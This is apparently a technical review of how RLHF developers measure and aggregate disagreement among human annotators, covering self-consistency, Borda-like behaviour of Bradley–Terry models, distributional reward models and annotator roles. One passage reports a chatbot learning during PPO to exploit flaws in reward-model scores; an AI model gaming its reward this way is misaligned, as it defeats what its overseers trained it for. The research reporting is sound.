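Repeating the question doesn't show how many people lack a preference. The figures in this example fit a pool in which 55% always choose A, 15% always choose B and 30% guess. They also fit a pool in which everybody leans one way, 74% towards A and 26% towards B, and chooses accordingly 92% of the time. A "no preference" button would distinguish the two, because 30% of people would press it in the first pool and nobody would in the second. The button alone can't measure τ, because it doesn't show whether people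 who choose A or B would choose the same way again. With both the button and repeated questions, a developer can estimate all three quantities.

A single no-preference button still combines two kinds of answer. One annotator may find the replies equally good, while another can't rank them because one is kinder and the other more honest. Saravanan and colleagues show that separate options for "equally good" and "can't compare" are enough to measure the share of each answer.

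Ties can account for much of the apparent disagreement. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people compared the output of AI systems that generate research ideas. They gave the same answer on 44% of comparisons (confidence interval 30% to 58%) and opposite preferences on 10%. On the other 46%, one person recorded a tie and the other a preference. If the form had not allowed ties and they had chosen at random instead, they would have given opposite preferences on at least 33% of comparisons.

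Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on synthetic data generated from the same constructions as their proofs. A program had to decide whether to average out the disagreement, personalise, or ask for more information. With forced choices alone, it did about as well as guessing. Adding only repeats or only a "no preference" option let it identify one of the three cases, but it needed both to identify all three reliably. The simulations confirm the algebra but can't show how real annotators behave.

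The formula requires a person's two answers to be independent, given that person's inclinations, but annotators can remember their first answer. Latent-class models rely on a similar assumption about different annotators. Suppose everyone is wavering, but on the second occasion 60% of people remember their first answer and repeat it. Only 20% of answers then change, and the formula gives a τ of 0.6 when the true value is zero. A real change of mind lowers the estimate of τ, because the formula counts it as wavering.

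Even an accurate τ doesn't explain why people differ. Someone who always picks the longer reply adds to persistent disagreement just as much as someone with a firm moral view.

### How often people disagree with themselves

Some of the best data on repeated moral choices come from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), in which participants chose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of its two studies, 82 people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. On the three easy comparisons, participants chose their usual patient at least 99% of the time. The table covers the three contested comparisons. Its last three columns are estimates calculated from the study's averages and standard deviations.

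| Split of answers | How often people made their usual choice | Two people disagree | Same person disagrees | Persistent disagreement, τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63–37 | 85.8% | 46.5% | 20.4% | 0.52 |
| 53–47 | 86.4% | 49.8% | 19.4% | 0.61 |
| 72–28 | 87.9% | 40.4% | 17.1% | 0.47 |

On these estimates, only 56% to 61% of the disagreement between people was persistent, even though people stuck to their usual choice 86% of the time. The true share may be lower, because participants saw each comparison up to 20 times and may have remembered some of their answers. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their characteristics to make this less likely.

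Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and more often when the trade-offs were harder. Some participants based their choices on fewer and fewer characteristics as the sessions went on, while others kept changing how much weight they gave to each one.

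Keswani and colleagues point out that relying on fewer characteristics could reflect fatigue, which a developer should ignore, or people working out what matters to them, which a developer should respect. Choices alone don't show which it is. Interviews give some evidence that people work out their views as they go. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), four participants changed their minds about whether a characteristic was relevant while reasoning about it. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, two of them reconsidered whether a patient's dependents should count.

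Repeated judgments of chatbot replies are rarer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of replies to their own past queries and judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). In the rest, they switched to the other reply or rated the two about the same. People repeated 74% of the choices they had first marked "much better" and 59% of those they had marked "slightly better", but with so few comparisons this difference could be due to chance.

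The researchers then kept only the "much better" judgments for their reward model, which left 291 pairs out of 821 usable judgments. This probably made the labels more reliable, but it also removed every pair on which people had a mild preference or none. We also can't calculate τ from this study, because each participant judged replies to their own queries, so no pair was judged by more than one person.

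Chew and colleagues also measured how often the annotators in their sentence-pair data rejected their own labels when reviewing them two months later, which is an easier test than labelling the items again. The typical odds of rejection were 0.08, or a probability of about 7%. On ambiguous items, the odds that a label differed from the consensus were nine times as high as on other items, but the odds that the annotator later rejected it were about a third lower. We would expect this pattern if the disagreement were persistent. However, the researchers had identified the ambiguous items partly from the annotation patterns, which exaggerates the ninefold difference.

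These rates, like the 25% that Xu and Jurgens cite for language tasks, vary too much for a developer to use a rate from another project. They depend on the difficulty of the items, the time between answers and what counts as a change.

### Answers without a preference behind them

Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which argues that RLHF may not reflect genuine preferences, cites a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse. Converse found that on several political issues, people's answers barely predicted how they answered the same questions later. Such answers are called non-attitudes, and people may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

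People also construct preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. They choose differently when given a 90% survival rate than when given a 10% mortality rate, although the two mean the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues regard a constructed preference as weak evidence of a person's values and a non-attitude as no evidence at all. They accept that if someone chooses A in 75% of contexts, training a model on that weak preference can be reasonable.

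To look for both in preference data, they searched PRISM for cases where the same person had rated the same reply to the same prompt more than once. In 44 of these, the ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, and they sorted those 44 by likely cause.

| Likely cause | Cases | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 36.5 points |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 33.1 points |
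| Confusion or failure to read carefully | 4 | 31.0 points |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | 22.0 points |

One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

The ratings were clearly unstable, but the table is weaker evidence of why. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences mainly by whether the content gives people something to have a preference about, as a controversial question does and a greeting does not. Their finding that all the inconsistencies on generic content were non-attitudes therefore follows largely from the definition. The 44 cases also include only inconsistent ratings, so they don't show how common non-attitudes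 are in PRISM as a whole.

A separate test used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. When the same person rated two prompts that meant the same thing but were worded differently, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request with different wording.

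Removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half had rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases harm ratings downwards. Another possible explanation is that the scale makes strict annotators look more reliable, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. In that case, filtering by consistency would remove lenient people as well as careless ones. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question whether this filtering leads to better reward models.

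They also considered whether carelessness could explain the results, and reported that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks. An annotator's demographic traits, politics and psychology predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer can't avoid it by recruiting different people.

Consistency checks do not detect disagreement that arises because annotators interpret the question differently. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each may give the same answer every time they are asked, and their disagreement will persist. The remedy is to clarify the instructions, since personalising the chatbot would only hide the misunderstanding.

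### Causes of divergence in preference data

Zhang and colleagues looked for causes of disagreement in the replies themselves. The table gives their full list for MultiPref and for HelpSteer2, in which three to five annotators scored each reply separately. The columns add up to more than 100% because causes can overlap.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
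| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |
| An ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| A choice between two refusals | 20% | 0% |
| A choice between refusing and complying | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is capable of | 4% | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. Their examples do show real differences between the replies for people to disagree about. But the researchers inferred the causes by reading the examples and did not ask the annotators to choose again. Someone who picked the shorter of two recipes may always like short answers or may just have been in a hurry. The table therefore describes what people disagreed about, but not how much of the disagreement would persist if they chose again.

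The best candidates for persistent disagreement are pairs where annotators strongly preferred opposite replies. These made up 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. MultiPref also let annotators record ties, so it contains some information about α. Estimating τ would require asking the same annotators again.

The shares also depend on the prompts. Disputes over safety and two kinds of refusal were common in the MultiPref sample but absent from the HelpSteer2 sample, so a developer can't assume that the disagreements in either dataset are representative of those in another project.

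### What to record, and what it costs

The easiest step is to keep the data most projects already collect: each vote, the annotator's anonymous identifier, the time, and the order in which the replies appeared. Adding "equally good" and "can't compare" to the form takes almost no work, although hurried annotators may use these options to avoid a hard choice. With "slightly better" and "much better" as options, annotators are less likely to record a mild preference as a tie. Asking for a short written reason on a sample of items can reveal that annotators understood the instructions differently.

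Asking the same person to label an item again costs more, but it is particularly useful where people have no common answer. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) argues that low agreement between people on a subjective task is weak evidence of poor quality, but that a careful annotator should still be self-consistent. The repeat should come days later, with the replies in a new order and among plenty of other items, so that people are less likely to remember their first answer.

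Measuring persistent disagreement separately for every comparison is unrealistic. Saravanan and colleagues' bound requires about 3,500 repeat pairs and 14,000 single votes on one comparison to guarantee an estimate within 0.1 of the true τ with 95% confidence. The bound is conservative, but even a few hundred repeats per comparison would be far too many. The formula also works for averages, so a developer can spread the repeats over many comparisons and estimate the average τ.

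For example, a developer could take 1,000 comparisons that have one vote each, ask the original annotator to judge each one again, and ask one other person to judge it too. If the disagreement rates were 15% and 42%, as in the worked example, the average τ would be 0.54, plus or minus about 0.08. The margin would be wider if a few people supplied most of the repeats.

This takes 2,000 extra judgments. Keswani and colleagues paid $12 an hour for 60 comparisons that took about 22 minutes, or 7 cents each. Chatbot replies take longer to read. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* paid $14 an hour for a half-hour task with about 15 comparisons, or 47 cents each, though participants also compiled a personal profile in that time. At these rates, the 2,000 judgments would cost about $150 to $930, before any recruitment fees.

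Getting people to return may be harder than paying them. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks in the larger kidney study, 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five. Those who return may be more careful than those who don't, which would make self-disagreement look lower than it is. Contractors who work on a project for weeks are easier to ask again than crowdworkers.

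An average over a whole dataset can hide large differences, since a few moral questions may account for nearly all the persistent disagreement. Estimating τ separately for factual, stylistic and moral comparisons, with the same precision for each, would take about three times as many judgments.

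## Which method gives better reward models

A reward model can be better in at least four ways. It may agree with the majority more often, predict more accurately how votes will divide, represent minority groups more accurately, or train a chatbot that behaves better. A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Different methods can also give the highest score to different replies.

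### How aggregation can change the winner

Suppose the dementia question has a third reply, C, which advises telling the father bluntly that his wife is dead. Of the annotators, 55% mainly want to spare him and rank the replies A, B, C. The other 45% mainly want to be honest with him and rank them B, C, A. The developer collects the same number of votes on each pair and trains a Bradley–Terry model on all the votes.

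| Pair | Actual votes | Majority label | Prediction after training on pooled votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 55% for A | A | 37% for A |
| A and C | 55% for A | A | 73% for A |
| B and C | 100% for B | B | 82% for B |

Majority labels rank A first because it wins both of its comparisons. Pooled votes rank B first, with a score 0.53 higher than A's, although most annotators prefer A to B. Soft labels give the same result as pooled votes.

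The reason is that the model has only one score per reply, so training can't match all three vote shares. The scores settle when the predicted and actual totals match for every reply *a*:

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

Here *P*(*a* ≻ *b*) is the share of annotators who prefer *a* to *b*. A's total is 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10, B's is 0.45 + 1.00 = 1.45, and C's is 0.45. A higher score always means a higher predicted total, so the scores have to rank B first, A second and C third.

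Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this holds in general. With unlimited data and equal sampling of all pairs, a Bradley–Terry model ranks replies by their Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by the average share of votes they win against the others. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes the rule's well-known weakness, that it can pass over an option that beats every other head-to-head, as A does here. However, 45% of annotators rank A last and nobody ranks B last. Which fact should count for more depends on what the judgments are for.

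The winner also depends on which comparisons the developer collects. A wins if C is left out of the data, or if the pair of A and B gets more than 4.5 times as many votes as each of the other pairs. So including C, which no annotator ranks first, can change whether the chatbot learns to give A or B.

In practice, majority labels may not favour A either. Suppose a dataset contains many questions like this one, and a separate random panel votes on each pair. With three-person panels, A wins 57% of the votes against each of B and C, while B always beats C, so B still gets the highest score. Majority labels put A on top only when the panels have at least 19 people.

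Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this way of counting rewards dishonest voting. If the 55% who favour A claimed to prefer the blunt reply (C) to the kind one (B), B's total would drop to 0.90 and C's would rise to 1.00, so A would win with 1.10.

An election has a short list of candidates, but a chatbot can produce an endless number of replies, and these change during training. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* gives this difference as a reason for caution. The Borda result is exact for a fixed set of replies whose scores can each be set independently, but it is only a guide to what a neural network will do.

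### When some people care more than others

Votes also don't record how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which are federal aid for low-income students. The information matters enormously to a minority, but a chatbot trained on the votes learns to leave it out.

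Pooling votes can give the highest score to one reply even when a majority prefers another that also has a higher average value. In another of their examples, 60% of people value the first reply at 10 and the rest value it at 0. The second reply is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the rest, and the third is worth 2 to everyone. The first reply has the highest average value (6, compared with 2.8 and 2) and beats each of the others by 60% to 40%. A Bradley–Terry model still gives the second reply the highest score, because it beats the third by 90% to 10%.

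No method can reliably recover average values from comparisons alone. Suppose half of the annotators find reply A 3 points better than reply B, and the other half find it 1 point worse. On average, A is 1 point better. If half instead find A 1 point better and the other half find it 3 points worse, A is 1 point worse on average. The vote is 50–50 in both cases. Bradley–Terry scores do rank replies by average value if differences between people act like the same random noise on every reply, but this condition does not hold in the Pell Grant example.

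Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore propose distributional reward models, which give each reply a range of scores instead of a single one. One version predicts a mean *r* and a standard deviation *s* for each reply, so that

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version, the categorical model, assigns probabilities to a set of evenly spaced scores. It can therefore represent a reply that some people love and others hate. In both versions, a wide distribution indicates that something the model can't see, such as who is voting, affects how people judge the reply.

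The researchers tested these models on Anthropic's preference data, in which crowdworkers had judged half of the pairs by which reply was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. They mixed the halves and withheld which instruction applied to each pair, so that the two instructions represented two groups with different values. In the mean-and-variance version, the reply itself explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained only on helpfulness labels, 77% with only harmlessness labels, and 53% with both. The lower figure for the mixed data indicates that the model detected the conflict between the instructions without data on which one applied.

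The next test used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. The jailbreak rate is the share of these prompts on which the reward model scored the harmful reply above a safe one. Helpfulness accuracy is the share of ordinary pairs on which the model agreed with the crowdworkers. The risk-averse versions score each reply by the bottom 1% of its distribution.

| Reward model | Labels | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
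|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The benefit came from risk aversion. Without it, the distributional models preferred harmful replies more often than the ordinary model did. The risk-averse categorical model's jailbreak rate was just over half the ordinary model's, and its helpfulness accuracy was two points lower.

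Risk aversion works well here because the contested replies are the harmful ones. But it penalises replies that divide people, whatever the reason. On the dementia question, it could give both the comforting and the truthful reply lower scores than vague advice that nobody strongly objects to.

### Separating quality from disagreement

Another problem with the mean-and-variance model is that preferences alone don't uniquely determine its means and variances. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number, leaves all the predicted votes unchanged. For example, a 60% vote for A fits a gap of 0.25 between the means with a combined spread of 1 just as well as a gap of 2.5 with a combined spread of 10. Because annotators only compare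 replies to the same prompt, the scale can also differ between prompts, so a larger spread on one prompt doesn't necessarily mean more disagreement.

Their solution is to add two labels to each reply, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. These "anchors" amount to rating the reply bad, normal or good. If a reply has probability *q*<sub>k</sub> of exceeding threshold *k*, and *z*<sub>k</sub> = Φ⁻¹(*q*<sub>k</sub>), then

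$$s = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

For example, if the thresholds are 0 and 1, a reply with an 84% chance of exceeding the first and a 50% chance of exceeding the second has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.

Most preference datasets lack such labels, so Fang and colleagues took them from an existing reward model, Skywork, or from AI judges. They trained reward models of three sizes on four datasets with several votes per pair, using majority labels, soft labels, and the mean-and-variance model with and without anchors. The table shows results for the smallest size, with anchors from Skywork. Accuracy is measured on RewardBench, a benchmark in which each pair has an accepted better reply. The Brier score is measured on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences. It is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the recorded choice, so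 lower is better, and always predicting 50% would give 0.25.

| Training data | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, soft | Accuracy, anchored | Brier, majority | Brier, soft | Brier, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 58.6% | 44.7% | 67.0% | 0.288 | 0.248 | 0.247 |
| HelpSteer2 | 73.5% | 72.2% | 74.9% | 0.241 | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| HelpSteer3 | 64.8% | 69.1% | 71.6% | 0.291 | 0.276 | 0.254 |
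| PersonalLLM | 68.6% | 71.3% | 71.7% | 0.310 | 0.262 | 0.245 |

Neither majority nor soft labels consistently gave more accurate reward models, and each did better on two datasets. Soft labels did poorly on MultiPref, but not with the largest model, which scored 72.6% with soft labels and 69.0% with majority labels. On PPE-P, which tests whether a model picks the reply that people chose, the small models' accuracy differed by at most one percentage point between the two kinds of label.

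The choice between soft and majority labels mattered more for the predicted probabilities. After training on majority labels from three of the four datasets, the small model's predictions were worse than always answering 50%. Soft labels gave better Brier scores on those three and tied on HelpSteer2, as we would expect if majority labels exaggerate how far people agree. The largest model, however, had a better Brier score with majority labels on HelpSteer2 (0.235, compared with 0.248). Because the benchmarks record one answer per pair, they don't directly test how well a model predicts the vote on any particular pair.

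The mean-and-variance model without anchors performed about as well as training with soft labels. Adding anchors usually helped, but that may be because the small models learned from a better judge, Skywork, rather than because the anchors separated quality from disagreement. Skywork itself scored 93.1% on RewardBench and 66.5% on PPE-P, higher than any of the small models trained with its labels. Training the ordinary Bradley–Terry model with the same extra labels would have tested this explanation.

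Copying the AI judge probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 81.7% on RewardBench, while a medium-sized model trained on HelpSteer3 with both soft labels and the judge's labels scored 83.8%. The same model scored 79.4% with soft labels alone.

The meaning of the estimated spread is less clear. In the theory, the anchors come from the same distribution of human judgments as the votes, but in the experiments they come from one AI system's score for each reply, which contains no disagreement between people. The spread may partly reflect how hard it is to predict that system's ratings.

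### Why a single score can't fit everyone

Even a perfectly trained model can't always fit pooled votes with one score per reply. Suppose three equally large camps rank the replies A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two-thirds of annotators then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. To fit these votes, a Bradley–Terry model would have to score A 0.69 above B, B 0.69 above C, and C 0.69 above A, which is impossible. The best fit gives all three the same score. This kind of loop is called a Condorcet cycle, but votes can be impossible to fit even without one. The earlier example with two camps has no cycle, and its best-fitting scores still get all three vote shares wrong.

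Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study how this problem depends on the detail with which a model represents replies. A reward model first converts each reply into a list of numbers, and replies with identical numbers get identical scores. Dong and colleagues show that the loss above the theoretical minimum has exactly two parts:

$$\text{excess loss} = \text{embedding loss} + \text{agreement cost}$$

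The embedding loss comes from treating different replies as the same, and the agreement cost from preferences that no single set of scores can fit. In a version of the cycle, a crude representation merges A and C. The vote between B and the merged reply is then 50–50, so the contradiction disappears, but the model has to give A and C the same score. A richer representation separates A and C and brings the contradiction back.

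Dong and colleagues measured the embedding loss and the agreement cost on synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings, and human preferences between chatbot replies. As representations became more detailed, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, so they argue that the most detailed representation isn't always best.

A detailed representation that keeps every distinction a cruder one makes can also reproduce every score the cruder one allows. With unlimited data and perfect training, its total loss therefore can't be higher. In the cycle example, the total loss is the same for both representations, at about 0.057 per comparison. More detail exposes contradictions between annotators but doesn't create them. If an intermediate level of detail works best, the cause must be something else, such as limited data, imperfect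 training or representations that don't preserve each other's distinctions.

The contradictions come from pooling different annotators' votes. In Dong and colleagues' model, each annotator has a consistent set of scores, so a reward model given each annotator's identity could fit everyone's votes. It would need much more data per person, and a developer who wanted one reply for all users would still have to combine the scores.

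### Separate rewards for groups

A compromise is to learn one reward for each group of annotators. Fang and colleagues distinguish such methods, which use information about annotators, from models that give each reply a distribution. The best-known example is MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024. It trains the chatbot to do as well as possible for whichever group is worst off:

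$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_g(x,y)\big]$$

Here π is the chatbot, *y* is a reply it produces, and *r*<sub>g</sub> is the reward for group *g*. Training also includes the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

The earlier example of the two camps shows the difference if each camp gives 2 points to its favourite reply, 1 to its second choice and 0 to its last.

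| Reply | Points from the 55% | Points from the 45% | Average | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1.10 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1.45 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 0 |

Both rules select B here. If the second camp shrank to 5% of annotators, A's average would rise to 1.90 and B's would fall to 1.05, so averaging would select A. MaxMin would still select B, because it doesn't take group size into account. This protects a small minority whose needs would have little effect on the average, but it also protects a small group of spammers if the grouping method wrongly classifies them as a community.

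MaxMin also requires the groups' scores to be comparable. Preference data don't ensure this, because adding a constant to all of a group's scores doesn't change its predicted votes. If we add 3 to every score from the second camp, the worst-off group's score becomes 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, and MaxMin chooses A. The developer has to set a common scale, for instance by giving each group's scores the same average and spread, and this choice can determine the winner.

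Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested whether feedback from different groups produces different chatbots. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate AI-written replies to prompts about gender. They then trained seven language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on each group's feedback, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't need a separate reward model. An AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored the trained models' replies from 0 to 1 for toxicity and marked whether each reply showed awareness of the user's emotions.

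Feedback from women led to toxicity scores 0.035 lower than feedback from men did. Feedback from liberals raised emotional awareness by 0.049 compared with feedback from conservatives, and feedback from White participants raised it by 0.046 compared with feedback from Black participants. These differences were statistically significant but small. They don't show that any group was better served, because nobody asked members of these groups which chatbot they preferred. Conservative and Black participants had rated the original replies as more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants had, so they may judge emotional awareness differently from the AI judge.

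Members of the same group also disagreed widely. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 within the six groups, so a reward for all women or all conservatives would average over many conflicting views.

Direct evidence on accuracy for minorities therefore still comes mostly from classifiers, such as those Ivey and colleagues trained for NUTMEG, and the results are mixed. Xu and Jurgens find that fairness evaluations in this field mostly describe differences between groups and seldom include a criterion for which differences would be acceptable.

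### How the trained chatbots behave

Ali and colleagues also compared five ways of handling disagreement. They had 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 replies, about three per reply, on a five-point scale. Raters disagreed on roughly 85% of the replies. The table shows how much each method lowered toxicity compared with the untrained models, averaged over all seven models.

| Training data | Reduction in toxicity |
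|---|---|
| All individual ratings | 0.242 |
| Average rating, rounded | 0.229 |
| Majority rating | 0.158 |
| One rating, chosen at random | 0.146 |
| Only replies with unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Using all the ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority voting throws it away.

The amount of data could explain some of this. Keeping every rating gives about three times as many training labels as keeping one per reply, and the researchers don't report matching the sizes of the training sets. Requiring unanimity leaves only about 15% of the replies, so its poor result may have little to do with disagreement. But averaging leaves one label per reply, as majority voting does, and it did almost as well as keeping every rating, so the amount of data doesn't fully explain the advantage over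 majority voting.

The five-point scale also put majority voting at a disadvantage. Three raters choosing among five options may well pick three different ones, and the researchers broke such ties at random. This may be why majority voting did hardly better than picking one rating at random. Averaging uses the order of the options, so ratings of 1, 2 and 4 become a 2, while a tie-break could give any of the three. The result is evidence against majority votes on fine-grained ratings with few raters, but weaker evidence against them for choices between two replies, where three votes always produce a majority.

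A chatbot that avoided every sensitive subject would get a low toxicity score, so a low score doesn't show that a chatbot follows people's judgments. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time on a sample of 50 replies, but the study didn't test whether the trained chatbots matched the distribution of opinion among the raters.

Fang and colleagues give some evidence about what happens when a chatbot trains against a reward model for a long time. They tested reward models trained on MultiPref in two ways. In best-of-*N* selection, a small language model wrote up to 64 replies to each of 500 prompts and the reward model picked one. In the second test, the language model trained on the reward model's scores with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. A larger reward model, UltraRM-13b, scored the results.

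Majority labels, soft labels and the mean-and-variance model performed similarly in best-of-*N* selection. During reinforcement learning, quality soon fell with majority labels and the mean-and-variance model, as the language model learned to exploit flaws in the scores. The anchored models remained stable and did best in both tests. In best-of-*N* selection, lowering the scores of replies with a large estimated spread improved the results further.

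So two reward models can look equally good when they choose among existing replies but differ when a chatbot learns to maximise their scores. Exaggerated score gaps might explain the decline with majority labels, since they would give the chatbot larger rewards for features that annotators only slightly favoured. The experiment didn't test this explanation, which also can't account for the decline of the mean-and-variance model, because that model was trained on soft labels.

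### Simulated people and missing comparisons

In several of these experiments, AI systems or artificial differences stood in for people with different values.

| Experiment | Source of the disagreement | Judge of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Siththaranjan and colleagues, jailbreaks | Crowdworkers with two different instructions | Prepared pairs of safe and harmful replies |
| Fang and colleagues, MultiPref and HelpSteer | Human annotators | Benchmarks and, for MultiPref, another reward model |
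| Fang and colleagues, PersonalLLM | Ten reward models, each casting a vote | Benchmarks |
| Ali and colleagues | Human participants | GPT-4o-mini |

Substituting reward models for human annotators matters most for PersonalLLM, where majority labels had the worst Brier score. Its ten reward models may disagree for technical reasons that have little to do with how people differ, and unlike people, they don't get tired or change their minds. A separate problem is that UltraRM-13b, one of the AI judges, gives every reply a single score, so it can't show whether a chatbot serves people who disagree with that score.

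None of these experiments compares all four methods on the same votes. Fang and colleagues come closest to doing this for majority and soft labels, and Ali and colleagues compare majority labels with individual ratings. Neither study estimates annotators' reliability, as Shejole and colleagues do, or predicts individual annotators' choices.

To compare the four kinds of reward model fairly, researchers would train them all on the same pairs, with several votes per pair and a record of who cast each one. They would also give each model the same number of training examples, since extra labels may explain part of Ali and colleagues' result. They could then measure how well each model predicts the majority, the vote shares and each group's choices among new annotators, and ask members of those groups to judge the resulting chatbots.

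The test would also need some questions with answers that experts can check, so that a latent-class model gets credit for correctly overruling a careless majority. This is the model's main strength, but it lowers the model's scores for agreement with the majority and usually for fit to the vote shares.

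## What annotators' judgments are for

Whether a latent-class model should override the majority label depends on what the developer wanted from the annotators. The majority can be wrong about a calculation, but if the annotators were voting on a policy, overriding the majority overturns their decision. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles that annotators can play. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider, give evidence about a fact, or hold some authority to decide how the system behaves. Developers rarely say which role they have in mind, although each calls for a different way of collecting and combining labels.

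### Three roles for annotators

When annotators extend the designers' judgment, the right answer is whatever the designers would have said. Designers should therefore recruit people who tend to agree with them and ask questions such as "Which reply best fits company policy?" Agreement is a sensible quality check, especially with labels the designers wrote themselves, and they can overrule any answer they dislike. Coyne thinks one label per item is usually enough, because disagreement is noise around a single target. A latent-class model also fits this role well, since the designers can label some items themselves as a reference standard. But designers may disagree with one another, as Ziegler and colleagues did when they judged their own task.

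Annotators who give evidence know something that the developer doesn't, so it would be irrational to ignore them. They may know a fact about the world, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct. In that case, the developer needs annotators with relevant expertise and should ask them to use it ("Given what you know, is this true?"). The developer then aggregates their judgments to find the correct answer. Agreement among the experts is a useful check, unless they all make the same mistake.

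The fact may instead be about a community, such as how many people find a joke offensive. Annotation is then a kind of opinion poll. A developer can recruit a representative sample and ask for their own views, or recruit people who know the community well and ask what most of its members would think. Low agreement doesn't indicate poor work here, because a community split 60–40 should produce votes split 60–40. The right summary is a soft label, with votes weighted to match the population if the sample doesn't.

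If annotators have authority, their answers count because of who they are. A designer who thinks the annotators chose badly still has a reason to comply, just as a losing candidate has a reason to accept the result of an election. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature" and argues that its members should be a random or representative selection of the public. The question should make clear that they are deciding something, as in "Should the system be able to produce this output?" Designers can't use agreement or their own labels as a quality check, because removing people for unusual answers would disenfranchise them. They can still remove bots and people who never read the reply. How to combine the votes is then a question of fairness. Majority rule is the usual default, and many philosophers think it gives even the losers a reason to comply, particularly when they vote on many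 issues and can expect to win some of them.

### One reply, three answers

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to go without food for ten days, and it replies with a day-by-day plan. Ten annotators, three of them doctors, judge whether the reply is harmful. All three doctors and one of the other seven say it is. The developer knows from other items that the doctors are right about medical risks 90% of the time and the others 60% of the time. Only 1% of the chatbot's users are doctors.

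| What the developer wants to know | Method | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Would the plan injure people who followed it? | Latent-class model | Almost certainly (99%) |
| How many users would call the reply harmful? | Vote shares, weighted to match the users | About 15% |
| Should the chatbot be allowed to give the plan? | Majority rule | Yes, by six votes to four |

For the medical question, with equal prior odds and independent errors, each doctor's vote multiplies the odds by 9 and each other vote by 1.5. The odds that the plan is dangerous are therefore

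$$\frac{9^3 \times 1.5}{1.5^6} \approx 96 \text{ to } 1$$

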